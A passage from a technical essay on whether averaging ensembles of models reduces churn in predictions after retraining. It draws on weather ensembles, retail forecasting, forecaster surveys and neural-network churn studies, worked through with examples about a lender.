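The change shared by all members may be a warranted revision, which an ensemble should preserve. But a corrupted batch of records would also affect every member, and averaging would preserve that effect too. If members train on the same records and differ only in their seeds, averaging removes only unwarranted change, though much of it may remain.

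### Voting instead of averaging

The lender could also have each member vote to accept or refuse, then follow the majority. The variance formula doesn't apply directly to votes, because a vote records only which side of the threshold a score is on.

Suppose all five members start at 0.45 and each has a 31% chance of crossing the threshold. Under majority voting, the decision flips if at least three cross. With independent changes, this happens 17% of the time, compared with 13% for averaging. With *r* = 0.4, the rates are 25% for voting and 24% for averaging. Voting does slightly worse because it discards information, but the gap closes as members are added. With unlimited members at *r* = 0.4, both methods flip this applicant's decision in 21% of updates.

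The two methods can differ much more when members disagree. If five members give scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the average is 0.37, a fairly safe acceptance, but the vote is three to two for refusal. If the third score then falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the vote flips while the average drops by only 0.004. Voting is more stable when one member's score is far off. If all five scores are 0.45 and one jumps to 0.75, the average rises to 0.51 and flips, but the vote is still four to one for acceptance. Averaging is therefore better when changes are small and roughly normal, and voting is better when a single member occasionally gives an extreme score.

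The second example also shows the limits of a general guarantee. *Wisdom of the Ensemble* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) proves that retraining never changes an averaged prediction by more than it changes the members' predictions on average. The theorem does not assume independence, because it follows from the partial cancellation of changes in opposite directions. If all members change identically, averaging removes none of the change. Wang and colleagues also note that an ensemble may be less consistent than its most consistent member.

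The guarantee covers the size of the change in scores, not each decision. When one of the five members' scores for the applicant jumped from 0.45 to 0.75, the members' scores changed by 0.06 on average and the ensemble's score also changed by 0.06, as the theorem allows. But the ensemble's decision changed, even though four of the five members' decisions did not.

### Correlated errors are not correlated changes

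People who build ensembles usually worry about correlated errors. If all five members underestimate the risk of self-employed applicants, their average will underestimate it too. But an error that stays the same from May to June does not contribute to churn.

To separate the two, write the error of member *i* in version *t*, meaning its score minus the applicant's true risk, as

$$e_{i,t}=b+a_i+c_t+u_{i,t}.$$

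Here *b* is an error that all members share and keep, and *a*ᵢ is one that member *i* keeps but the others don't share. The shared error *c*ₜ is new in each version, and *u*ᵢ,ₜ is new in each version and each member. If the applicant's true risk stays the same, the change between versions 1 and 2 is

$$D_i=(c_2-c_1)+(u_{i,2}-u_{i,1}).$$

Both lasting errors, *b* and *a*ᵢ, have cancelled. If the four parts are independent, and the parts that are new in version 2 are unrelated to those in version 1, the two correlations are

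$$\text{correlation of errors}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(c)}{\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(a)+\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(u)},\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(u)}.$$

Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose a hypothetical lender retrains five networks from new seeds every month, and all five lack the same information, such as applicants' savings. The networks share a large lasting error (variance 0.045), and each has a small independent error that is new each month (0.005). A second lender trains five models without randomness and gives each one different information about the applicant. Each model has its own large lasting error (0.045), and each month's new records add the same small error to all five (0.005). In both cases, a single model has a mean squared error of 0.050, and its monthly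 change has a standard deviation of 0.10.

| | Same missing information | Different information |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Correlation of changes | 0 | 1 |
| Mean squared error, one member | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Mean squared error, average of five | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| Standard deviation of change, one member | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of change, average of five | 0.045 | 0.10 |
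| Chance of a flip at 0.45, average of five | 13% | 31% |

Averaging makes the first lender's scores much steadier but barely more accurate. It removes most of the error in the second lender's scores but none of the instability. Real ensembles fall between these extremes, but the comparison shows why evidence about one correlation can't replace evidence about the other.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences were related and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of members, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The correlation is almost the same as the 0.4 in the lender's example, but it describes the models' errors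 at one moment, not how their answers change when the models are replaced. New versions of all nine models could repeat the same 51 mistakes, which would add nothing to churn, or correct them all, which would change the panel's answers on all 51 items.

A majority vote among one model's own answers also fails to remove some persistent errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), language models answered each question in three wordings with the same meaning. About 5% of the 23,170 observations were highly consistent and wrong, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer to all three wordings, so a majority vote would have returned the error. Rewording a question is not the same as retraining a model, but errors this stable could also carry over from one version to the next.

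Adding members to an ensemble can't correct an error that every member shares, but new evidence can. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports experiments in which a model kept a false judgement as its learning settled down. The remedy was to compare the judgement with the external truth and retrain the model on data relevant to the mistake. Such a correction, if successful, would count as churn, and in an ensemble the change would ideally be shared by every member.

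### Why diverse predictions can still change together

The usual advice for building an ensemble is to choose accurate members that disagree. Krogh and Vedelsby gave the reason in a short 1994 paper, *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Let *f*ᵢ be the members' predictions, *f̄* their average and *y* the truth. Then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

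The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread around the average. Krogh and Vedelsby called this spread the ambiguity, and later writers often call it diversity. The result follows from writing each member's error as the ensemble's error plus the member's difference from the average, then squaring and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the differences add up to zero. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) includes this result in a wider theory that covers other measures of error.

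Suppose the true number of December defaults is 100, and in September five models forecast 90, 100, 105, 110 and 115. Their average is 104, so the ensemble's squared error is 16. This equals the members' average squared error, 90, minus their diversity, 74. The ensemble's squared error can never exceed the members' average, but adding bad forecasters to increase diversity will raise that average too.

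Krogh and Vedelsby observed that diversity can be measured without knowing the truth, but warned that low diversity does not imply low error, since members that share a strong bias will agree. Such agreement is common in forecasting. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) write in *Forecast combinations* that forecasts seldom fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information.

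In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that diversity helped when combining language models' forecasts of world events. They tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, and scored each on 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. The best combination used four different models. Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace because it disagreed more with the other leading models, though it was only third in accuracy. Dropping it lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, while dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Because there were only 113 questions, Aitchison and co-authors consider the ranking more reliable than the exact effect sizes.

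All of this concerns predictions at one moment. Suppose October's figures raise each of the lender's five forecasts by 10, to 100, 110, 115, 120 and 125. The diversity is still 74, but the ensemble's forecast also rises by 10, from 104 to 114, so averaging has removed none of the revision.

Averaging can remove all of the change even when the models start with identical forecasts. Suppose all five models forecast 104 in September, then forecast 90, 100, 105, 110 and 115 in October. The individual revisions range from −14 to +11, but the average is still 104.

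The same algebra explains both cases. Replace each prediction with the member's change *D*ᵢ, and replace the truth with zero:

$$\bar D^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}D_i^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(D_i-\bar D)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared change equals the members' average squared change minus the diversity of their changes. When every forecast rose by 10, that diversity was zero, so averaging removed none of the change. When the five models started together and spread out, the diversity and the average squared change were both 74, so the ensemble's forecast did not change. The identity holds for any single update, whether or not the changes are normally distributed or independent, and the lender can calculate both terms before knowing who defaults.

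Diversity within each version still limits how much of the change averaging can remove. Members that agree closely both before and after an update must have changed by similar amounts. The standard deviation of their changes can't exceed the sum of their standard deviations in the two versions. If the five forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 defaults in September and 2 in October, the diversity of their changes is at most 4², or 16. If the members' average squared revision were 100, averaging could reduce it to 84 at best.

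## Are combined forecasts revised less?

Weather services have averaged forecasts for decades, but their ensembles differ from the lender's. A weather service runs one model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because nobody can measure the current state of the atmosphere exactly. One run, called the control, starts from the best estimate, and the others start from small perturbations of it. Some hours later, the service repeats this with newer observations. The model changes only in occasional upgrades, so almost all revisions come from new inputs rather than new parameters.

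### Weather forecasts from perturbed starting points

*"Jumpiness" of the ECMWF and Met Office EPS Control and Ensemble-Mean Forecasts* (Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson, 2009) compared the control forecast with the ensemble mean at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the UK's Met Office. Over 18 months of European forecasts, the ensemble mean was steadier than the control at both centres. A workshop paper, *Forecast Inconsistencies*, extended the comparison to two and a half years, from February 2007 to August 2009, using forecasts issued 12 hours apart for the same moment, up to about 15 days ahead.

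Averaging smooths a weather map, and a smoother map would look steady even if its pattern kept shifting. Zsótér and colleagues therefore divided the average difference between two successive maps by how much the values varied from place to place within them. Even after this adjustment, the ensemble mean was steadier than the control forecast from about 72 hours ahead, and its advantage increased until day 15.

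Averaging helps more at longer horizons because the members' changes are less correlated. In a sample from January and February 2008, Zsótér and colleagues found that the correlation between the control's changes and the ensemble mean's was 0.95 at 60 hours, 0.73 at 156 hours and 0.31 at 348 hours. If the control were an ordinary member of a very large ensemble, both this correlation and the ratio of the ensemble mean's typical change to a single member's would equal √*r*, where *r* is the correlation between two members' changes. Averaging would then shrink the typical change by 5% at 60 hours, 27% at 156 hours and 69% at 348 hours. These figures are rough because the other members are centred on the control and so follow it more closely than they follow each other.

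The ensemble mean also zigzagged less than the control forecast. Zsótér and colleagues counted a "flip" whenever a forecast changed by more than half its own average change (a root mean square), and a "flip-flop" when two flips in a row went in opposite directions. Flips were about equally common in both forecasts, but that follows largely from the definition. If changes are normally distributed, about 62% of them exceed half the average, whatever their typical size. Flip-flops are more informative because they also depend on the order of the changes, and the ensemble mean had noticeably fewer of them, especially in the medium range.

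Sometimes the whole ensemble switched back and forth together. The first of three successive forecasts for noon on 23 February 2008 showed a ridge of high pressure over the UK, the second showed a more westerly flow, and the third showed the ridge again. The ensemble mean shifted in the same way as the control forecast, with somewhat smaller swings.

Much of this shared change seems to have come from each centre's own model or its estimate of the starting conditions, rather than from new observations. Weather centres exchange most of their observations, so a revision that the observations justified should tend to appear at both centres. But the two centres' forecasts moved together much less than the control and ensemble mean did within either centre. Zsótér and colleagues concluded that neither ensemble sampled the uncertainty in its model and starting conditions well enough.

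Hurricane forecasts show a similar pattern. *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) examined 139 cases from the 2019–21 seasons, using ensembles from ECMWF, the Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. When a five-day forecast was updated 12 hours later, the ensemble mean moved sideways, across the storm's path, by 80–90 km on average. ECMWF's average sideways error at five days was about 175 km, so an update typically moved the forecast by about half the average error.

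Adding members would not have made the ensemble mean move much less between runs. ECMWF's 51 members were typically about 175 km from their mean at five days. If their positions were normally distributed, random sampling would move the mean by only about 35 km between two runs. Because the squares of independent movements add, the mean of an unlimited ensemble would still move by more than 70 km. Some of that movement is warranted, because the later run has newer observations.

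Combining forecasts from different centres looks more promising. Before Hurricane Laura hit Louisiana in August 2020, ECMWF's successive ensembles alternated between the western and central Gulf coast as the most likely landfall, while the Met Office's forecasts for the same time stayed fairly steady. Only one case in the whole sample was an extreme outlier for back-and-forth movement at more than one centre. Richardson and colleagues recommend considering combinations of several models, though they didn't measure how steady a combined forecast would be. If the shifts in the three centres' forecasts were independent and equally large, their average would move by about 50 km per update. The real figure is probably higher, since their forecasts draw on some of the same new information.

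Neither study supports using steadiness as a sign of accuracy. Zsótér and colleagues found that forecasts with no flips had errors similar to those with three in a row. In the hurricane study, the size of the latest change correlated only weakly with the error (0.18 to 0.29 for ECMWF at three to four and a half days), while the spread among ensemble members correlated more strongly (0.45 to 0.67). Total movement over a whole sequence of forecasts correlated with average error at 0.54 to 0.67, as expected when poor early forecasts need large corrections. Back-and-forth movement correlated at between −0.30 and about zero.

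### Are machine-learned weather forecasts steadier?

Germany's weather service put a machine-learned model, AICON, into full operation in March 2026. *AICON* (2026) compares the model's revisions with those of ICON, the service's conventional physics-based model, using the "flip-flop index". *Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) defines the index as the sum of the sizes of all revisions, minus the gap between the highest and lowest forecast, divided by the length of the sequence. If successive forecasts of Saturday's temperature are 20, 23, 21 and 22 degrees, the revisions add up to 6 degrees and the range is 3, which leaves 3 degrees of back-and-forth movement before the division. A forecast that climbed steadily from 20 to 23 would score zero.

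In April 2026, AICON had a lower index than ICON for wind speed, humidity, surface pressure and precipitation, both in the tropics and further north. Neither is an ensemble, so at first glance the comparison suggests that a learned model can be steadier without averaging.

However, AICON may do something like averaging internally. Its training minimises squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, that forecast shows a weaker storm spread over both. ECMWF's page *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes the same smoothness in the centre's own learned model and notes that ensemble means are well known for it.

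*AICON* reports that the model's fields vary less than ICON's at small scales. When Typhoon Sinlaku intensified in April 2026, ICON predicted too weak a storm, and AICON predicted an even weaker one. The flip-flop index is in the units of the forecast, so a forecast with smaller highs and lows will tend to score better. Dividing the index by the variation within each map, as Zsótér and colleagues did, would help show how much of AICON's advantage comes from its smoother fields.

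Learned models can also be members of an ensemble. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts for sites across the UK, giving the more accurate system 80% of the weight. A blend of the Met Office's physics-based ensemble and ECMWF's learned one was more accurate than either alone at every range from one to five days. Blending ECMWF's learned ensemble with its physics-based one worked less well because the two were "not very diverse", even though one solves physical equations and the other is a neural network. These results concern accuracy. A separate measurement would be needed to tell whether the two systems also change together from one run to the next, since forecasts with correlated errors don't necessarily change together.

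### Retail sales, where one model beat the ensembles

Zanotti tested averages of different kinds of algorithms on two retail sales datasets, M5 (daily sales) and VN1 (weekly sales). Each model learned from all the products in a dataset at once. Five of the ten models were conventional machine-learning methods (linear regression, random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the last three being versions of boosted trees), and the other five were neural networks. Zanotti forecast 28 days ahead on M5 and 13 weeks ahead on VN1, updated the forecasts every day or week for a year, and tried ten retraining intervals on each dataset. The four ensembles averaged the two, three, four and five most accurate models.

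Zanotti concludes that ensembling is "a powerful strategy" for making forecasts steadier, particularly when the members are diverse. His own figures for the most frequent retraining, shown in the table, provide a test of this claim. They give the average revision as sMAPC (symmetric percentage change), so lower numbers mean steadier forecasts.

| Dataset and ensemble | Average of the members | Steadiest member | Ensemble |
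|---|---|---|---|
| M5, two models | 6.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| M5, three models | 10.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| M5, four models | 21.6% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| M5, five models | 27.3% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| VN1, two models | 52.7% | 45.8% | 50.3% |
| VN1, three models | 55.3% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| VN1, four models | 43.8% | 9.2% | 16.7% |
| VN1, five models | 37.9% | 9.2% | 16.4% |

Every ensemble was steadier than its average member but less steady than its steadiest one. On M5, LightGBM alone (5.4%) was steadier than all four ensembles. On VN1, the best ensemble (16.4%) was much steadier than its three neural members (45.8% to 60.5%), but less steady than random forest (9.2%) and linear regression (8.5%).

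The steadier models were less accurate than the ensembles, though. On VN1, linear regression had the largest errors of the ten models, more than four times those of the five-model ensemble, and random forest's errors were about 21% larger than the ensemble's. On M5, LightGBM's errors were only about 2% larger than those of the two-model ensemble, so a retailer that cared mainly about stable orders could reasonably choose LightGBM. On VN1, the choice between random forest and the ensemble would depend on how much revisions cost the retailer.

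The drop on VN1 from 51.4% with three models to 16.7% with four is surprisingly large. Zanotti attributes it to diversity, since the first three models were neural networks and the fourth was a random forest. But averaging alone can't explain so large a drop if all the models forecast similar sales. The three networks make up three-quarters of the new average, so even if the random forest's 9.2% revision always went in the opposite direction, the average revision would be at least (3 × 51.4 − 9.2)/4, or about 36%.

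A more likely explanation is that percentage changes are unreliable for products that sell only occasionally. Suppose the networks' average forecast for such a product rises from 0.1 to 0.3 units, while the random forest's forecast stays at 1. The networks' revision is 0.2 units, which counts as 100%. The four-model average rises from 0.325 to 0.475, a revision of 0.15 units, which counts as 37.5%. Adding the random forest reduces the actual revision by a quarter but the percentage by almost two-thirds, mostly because it raises the forecast.

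Zanotti's second measure supports this explanation. It compares successive forecasts at 13 points of the predicted distribution and, according to its printed formula, is in units sold. On this measure, adding the random forest to the three networks lowered instability on VN1 only slightly, from 1.200 to 1.180. The random forest ranked second-steadiest of the ten models by percentage change but seventh by this measure. The two measures aren't fully comparable, because the second includes the width of the forecast's uncertainty range as well as its centre.

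The claim that larger ensembles are steadier also depends on the measure and the dataset. It holds for percentage changes on VN1 and for distributions on M5. Each added model made the ensemble less steady for percentage changes on M5. The two-model ensemble was the steadiest ensemble for distributions on VN1. A single model was steadier than every ensemble in all four comparisons.

These figures are limited evidence about retraining. On M5, Zanotti updated the forecasts daily but retrained weekly at most, so no more than one revision in seven involved new parameters. On VN1, the two-model ensemble's average revision was 50.3% with weekly retraining and 50.9% with none, so nearly all of its instability came from newer sales data. The five-model ensemble's average revision was 16.4% with weekly retraining and 13.5% with none.

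By contrast, two networks' revisions on VN1 fell from 56% and 60% to about 1% without retraining, so almost all of their instability came from retraining. Averaging several copies of these networks would have been a good test of whether ensembles reduce churn, but neither was accurate enough for any of the ensembles. The two networks also have identical results on VN1 for both accuracy measures and the distribution measure, which suggests a mistake in the tables.

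These results come from the 2025 version of the paper. In February 2026, Zanotti retitled it *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*. The new abstract covers ten models and three datasets. It recommends retraining less often and does not mention ensembles.

### Averaging one model's own forecasts

An ensemble can also consist of forecasts that one model made on different dates. The Met Office's regional ensemble combines six successive hourly runs with equal weights, partly to reduce oscillation. *Forking-Sequences* (Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) describes a network design used at Amazon that makes this possible with little computation. An ordinary forecasting network reprocesses the history for each forecast date, but a forking-sequences network reuses its intermediate calculations, so a single pass also produces the forecasts it would have made on every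 earlier date. The system can then average the forecasts for the same future day.

Potosnak and colleagues tested the design on 16 datasets containing over 100,000 series. They measured "excess volatility", which is high when a forecast is revised a lot without becoming more accurate. For a median forecast, it equals half the difference between the revision's size and the reduction in absolute error. If a forecast rises from 100 to 120, its excess volatility is zero if the outcome is 130, 10 if the outcome is 110, and 20 if the outcome is 90. Because the measure depends on the outcome, which isn't known when the forecast is revised, even an ideal forecaster would sometimes be penalized for responding to news that turned out to be misleading.

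Averaging reduced median excess volatility by between 10.2% and 13.2%, depending on the type of network, and hardly changed accuracy. For several pretrained forecasting models, it cut volatility by about 10% and worsened accuracy by less than 0.1%.

Most of this reduction follows from the weights. In the main experiment, each published forecast was 90% the newest forecast and 10% the previous published one. If successive revisions are uncorrelated and equally large, this rule shrinks the typical revision by just under 10%, whatever the model. The somewhat larger reductions in some networks may mean that their successive revisions tended to go in opposite directions, so that averaging cancelled more of each revision.

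Like any smoothing, averaging delays the response to news, but the delay is small at these weights. If news justifies raising a forecast from 100 to 130, the averaged forecast rises to 127 immediately and closes nearly all of the remaining gap at the next update.

Averaging didn't always offset the effect of the training method. With forking-sequences training and averaging, convolutional networks were 42% less volatile than those trained in the ordinary way, but LSTMs were 52% more volatile. The ordinary LSTMs were much less accurate, though, so their lower volatility would be little reason to prefer them.

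All of these averages use a single set of parameters. If Amazon retrained the network and its forecasts shifted, the recalculated older forecasts would shift too, and averaging would not remove the part of the shift they share. Including the forecasts that the old network published would make the change more gradual, but only by delaying the new network's influence.

### Why an average can react too little

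When members hold different information, their average can be too steady even if every member is rational. Suppose two analysts at the lender both forecast 100 defaults for December. In October, the first learns about layoffs at a factory and the second about a rise in rents. Each piece of news is equally likely to add or remove 10 defaults, independently of the other. In November, the analysts share what they know.

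Say both pieces of news are bad. Each analyst raises the forecast from 100 to 110 in October and to 120 in November, so the average rises by 10 twice. Anyone who saw the first rise in the average could have predicted the second. Yet neither analyst made a mistake. When the first analyst raised the forecast in October, the rent news was still as likely to be good as bad, so that analyst could not have predicted the next revision.

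If the news had been mixed, the average would have correctly stayed at 100. The table averages over all four combinations and also includes a forecaster who sees both pieces of news in October.

| | Squared revision, October | Squared revision, November | Total | Squared error after October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Average of both analysts | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
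| Forecaster with all the news | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The average of the two analysts' forecasts is steadier and more accurate than either one, but it responds too little to their combined news because it gives each analyst's information half weight. Uncertainty about December, measured as variance, falls by 200 between September and November, so an efficient forecast's squared revisions should total 200 on average. The averaged forecast's squared revisions total only 100 on average.

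In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), Coibion and Gorodnichenko looked for this pattern in surveys of professional forecasters. They regressed the average forecast's remaining error on its latest revision. A coefficient of zero would mean that the average reflected all the forecasters' information, and a positive coefficient would mean that it was revised too little. In the example with two analysts, the coefficient is 1, because the October revision is always followed by an equal one in November. For US inflation, they found a coefficient of about 1.2.

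Bordalo, Gennaioli and co-authors applied the same test to individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). For most of the economic variables they studied, individuals revised their forecasts too far, even though the average forecast often moved too little. Both can happen when forecasters see different news. Suppose two analysts each overreact by half, moving from 100 to 115 on news that justifies 110. Taken alone, each forecast should on average fall back by 5. But when both pieces of news are bad, the average is 115 and the right forecast is 120, so the average still has to rise. The test's coefficient is −1/3 for each analyst and +1/3 for their average.

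Smaller revisions to an average forecast can therefore have two causes. Averaging may have cancelled individual overreactions, which is an improvement, or it may have diluted new information that only some members had. A deep ensemble largely avoids dilution because all its members train on the same records. The risk is greater if the lender gives one model bank statements and another employment histories, although this is also a good way to diversify their errors.

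The lender could correct for dilution by enlarging the average's revisions. Doubling them gives exactly the right forecast in the example with two rational analysts, though it also makes the October revisions larger. But if both analysts had read the same news, the average would already have been right, and doubling its revision would overshoot. The lender needs to know how much of the members' information overlaps to choose the correction.

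## Does an ensemble of neural networks flip fewer predictions when it is retrained?

All members of a deep ensemble train on the same records, so new records can change every member in the same direction, and averaging does little to dilute what the members learn from them. Whether the ensemble flips fewer predictions than one network therefore depends on what differs between the old and new versions, and on what differs between members.

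Most experiments have changed only the seeds. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* did this with a network that predicts clicks on ads. Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, retrained classifiers of images and phishing websites. Hidey, Liu and Goel (2022), in *Reducing Model Churn*, retrained semantic parsers, which turn a spoken command into instructions that software can carry out. Two studies also changed the data. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, gave the new version extra examples, and Prastalo and Jablonka trained each version on a different resample of the data.

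| Study | Differs between versions | Differs between members | Members | Fall in flips | Fall if members were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large scale distributed neural network training* | seeds | seeds | 2 | 24% | 29% |
| Hidey and colleagues | seeds | seeds | 3 | 22–46% | 42% |
| Bahri and Jiang | seeds | seeds | 5 | 51–76% | 55% |
| Adam and colleagues | seeds and added data | seeds | 7 | 49–73% | 62% |
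| Prastalo and Jablonka, deep ensembles | seeds and one shared resample | seeds | 5 | 0–19% | 55% |
| Prastalo and Jablonka, bagging | seeds and each member's resample | seeds and resamples | 5 | 43–52% | 55% |

The last column gives the reduction in churn predicted by the formula for an averaged change, which is about 1 − 1/√*M* if the changes of the *M* members are independent. The comparison is rough because the studies count flips differently. Most of the measured reductions are close to this prediction, but those for deep ensembles retrained on a new resample are much smaller.

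### Retraining on the same data

Changing only the random seed causes considerable churn. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, two runs of an image classifier on the same data, each about 92% accurate, disagreed on 8.0% of test images. Starting both runs from the same initial weights lowered this to 5.7%, while using the same image order barely changed it (7.9%). With both fixed, churn was zero on an ordinary processor but still 3.7% on a graphics processor, because parallel arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable and the weights diverged within 100 training steps. Few of these flips seem to come from near-ties, since the predicted probabilities also differed substantially between runs.

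The 2018 advertising experiment measured how much predicted click probabilities differed between two trainings of the same network. The average difference was 0.029 for a single network and 0.022 for an ensemble of two, a fall of 24%. The experiment also tested codistillation, which trains two networks side by side and, after some ordinary training has made their predictions informative, penalises each network for differing from the other's current predictions. Codistillation lowered the difference to 0.019, 35% below that of a single network. Its advantage over the ensemble is small, since repeated runs varied by about 0.002, but engineers keep only one of the two networks, so it takes no more computation to run than a single network. Codistillation probably works because the penalty pulls both networks towards their average, so each gains some of the average's stability across retraining.

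Bahri and Jiang proposed a different single-network method, which replaces each training label with a blend that includes the labels of similar examples. They compared it with eight other methods and reported results for ensembles separately in an appendix. The table shows churn between runs, in per cent.

| Dataset | One network | Their method | Five networks | Fall from one to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
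| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.64 | 10.98 | 6.61 | 55% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.28 | 1.52 | 0.94 | 59% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 9.13 | 6.94 | 4.05 | 56% |
| Faces: smiling | 7.30 | 5.46 | 3.35 | 54% |
| Faces: high cheekbones | 10.18 | 7.70 | 4.95 | 51% |
| Phishing websites | 2.25 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 76% |

The ensemble had the lowest churn on every dataset but required five times the computation. Five of the six reductions are within about four percentage points of the 55% expected from independent members. The reduction for phishing was larger, which may be due to the distribution of its scores. Averaging removes the largest proportion of flips where scores are far from the threshold, so churn can fall by more than the 1/√*M* rule predicts when nearly all scores are far from it.

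Hidey and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of commands for which ten retrained parsers all gave exactly the same output. In one of their examples, a question about needing snow tyres for a drive through the Sierra Nevada, one run parsed it as a question about the weather and another as a question about road conditions. On four datasets, single parsers met this standard for 74–80% of commands, and ensembles of three met it for 84–88%. Ensembling reduced the share of commands with differing outputs by 41–46% on three of the datasets and by 22% on the fourth, which had only 700 test commands.

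Ensembles helped more when the training labels were noisy. In one test, Hidey and colleagues replaced a tenth of the labels with an older parser's second-best guesses, which were nearly always wrong. On one dataset, unanimity among single parsers dropped from 74% to 61%, but ensembles still reached 76%. Distillation, which trains a single network to copy the ensemble, lost most of the benefit on clean data. On the largest dataset, unanimity was 78.2% for ordinary parsers, 78.8% for parsers distilled from an ensemble, 83.0% for codistilled parsers and 88.2% for ensembles. Hidey and colleagues recommend codistillation because it doubles only the computation for training, whereas an ensemble of three triples the computation for both training and every answer.

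### Adding data, and the effect of accuracy

A lender that retrains its model every month changes the training data as well as the random seeds. Adam and colleagues simulated this kind of retraining on 13 datasets of images, text and tables. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they trained the old model on 30,000 images and the new model on the same images plus 10,000 more. Negative flips fell from 6.4% with single networks to 2.2% with ensembles of seven. Across the datasets, the reduction ranged from 49% to 73%.

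Ensembles probably did well here because the new training set contained all of the old one. The two versions therefore shared much of their sampling error, and a large part of the difference between them came from random seeds. Among the experiments with results at many ensemble sizes, the largest proportional change in data was on FairFace, a set of face photographs, where the training set doubled from 15,000 to 30,000 images. Single networks had a negative flip rate of 12.5%. The rate fell to 7.1% with three members, 5.5% with seven and 5.1% with nine, but was still 5.0% with 15. With 15 members, it would have fallen to about 3.2% if their changes had been independent. A change shared by the members would make the rate level off in this way.

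Adam and colleagues argue that most of the reduction in negative flips comes from the ensembles' higher accuracy, with only some additional benefit from lower variance. They cite earlier work for this, by Yan and colleagues in one place and by Zhao and colleagues in another. The argument is plausible because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to make new ones. Their own results allow a rough check, since the negative flip rate equals the new version's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors made on inputs the old version got right.

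| Dataset | Error rate, one network | Error rate, ensemble | Share of errors that are new, one network | Share that are new, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.6% | 13.1% | 37% | 17% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.4% | 8.8% | 45% | 20% |
| FairFace | 45.5% | 40.2% | 27% | 14% |
| Income prediction (Adult) | 15.0% | 14.6% | 19% | 9% |

On all four datasets, the share of errors that were new roughly halved. On the income data, the error rate hardly changed, yet negative flips fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. On the phishing data, Bahri and Jiang found that the ensemble was slightly less accurate than a single network but had a quarter of the churn. Higher accuracy therefore explains some of the reduction on these datasets, but not most of it. Averaging raises accuracy largely by reducing variance, which also reduces churn.

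Adam and colleagues report that Yan and colleagues had already found ensembles to be the most effective way to reduce negative flips. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep that benefit with ELODI, which trains a single network to reproduce an ensemble's average logits. That network took less computation to run than an ensemble but was not quite as accurate or as steady, and engineers still had to train separate ensembles for the old and new versions.

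That requirement matters for a lender with a single network already in use. When the lender replaces it with five networks, the difference between old and new scores still includes the old network's random variation. If seeds are the only source of change and each network's score has variance *v*, the difference has variance 2*v* when one network replaces another. When an average of five replaces one, the variance is *v* + *v*/5, or 1.2*v*, so churn falls by only 23%. The lender gets the full 55% reduction at the next update, when five networks replace five. Adam and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the deployed model and combining its output with the new one's.

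### Nine chemistry datasets

Prastalo and Jablonka studied a harder case, in which each version trains on a separate bootstrap sample of the records. Their classifiers predict properties of molecules and materials, such as whether a compound damages DNA or crosses from the blood into the brain. The training sets are small, from 304 to 4,658 examples. They kept nine of 17 datasets, on which a single network beat always guessing the more common class by at least five percentage points. One excluded dataset also seems to meet this condition, with a margin of 11.9 points.

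For each dataset, ten networks were trained on ten bootstraps, and all 45 pairs were compared. The networks' accuracies differed by 1.3–4.2 percentage points on average, but their labels differed on 8.0–21.8% of test examples. When one class was much rarer than the other, predictions for its members flipped two to four times as often. More data reduced churn only a little. On the dataset used for development, churn was 18.2% with 200 molecules and 16.1% with all 968, and it didn't fall steadily in between.

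They then compared deep ensembles and bagging with two methods that train only one network. Dropout averaging runs one network 20 times, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off, and averages the outputs. Weight averaging combines the parameters that one network had at different points in the second half of its training. The paper's main results table is labelled as an average over three ways of splitting the data into training and test sets, but its figures match those for only one of the three. The table here averages all three splits and shows churn in per cent.

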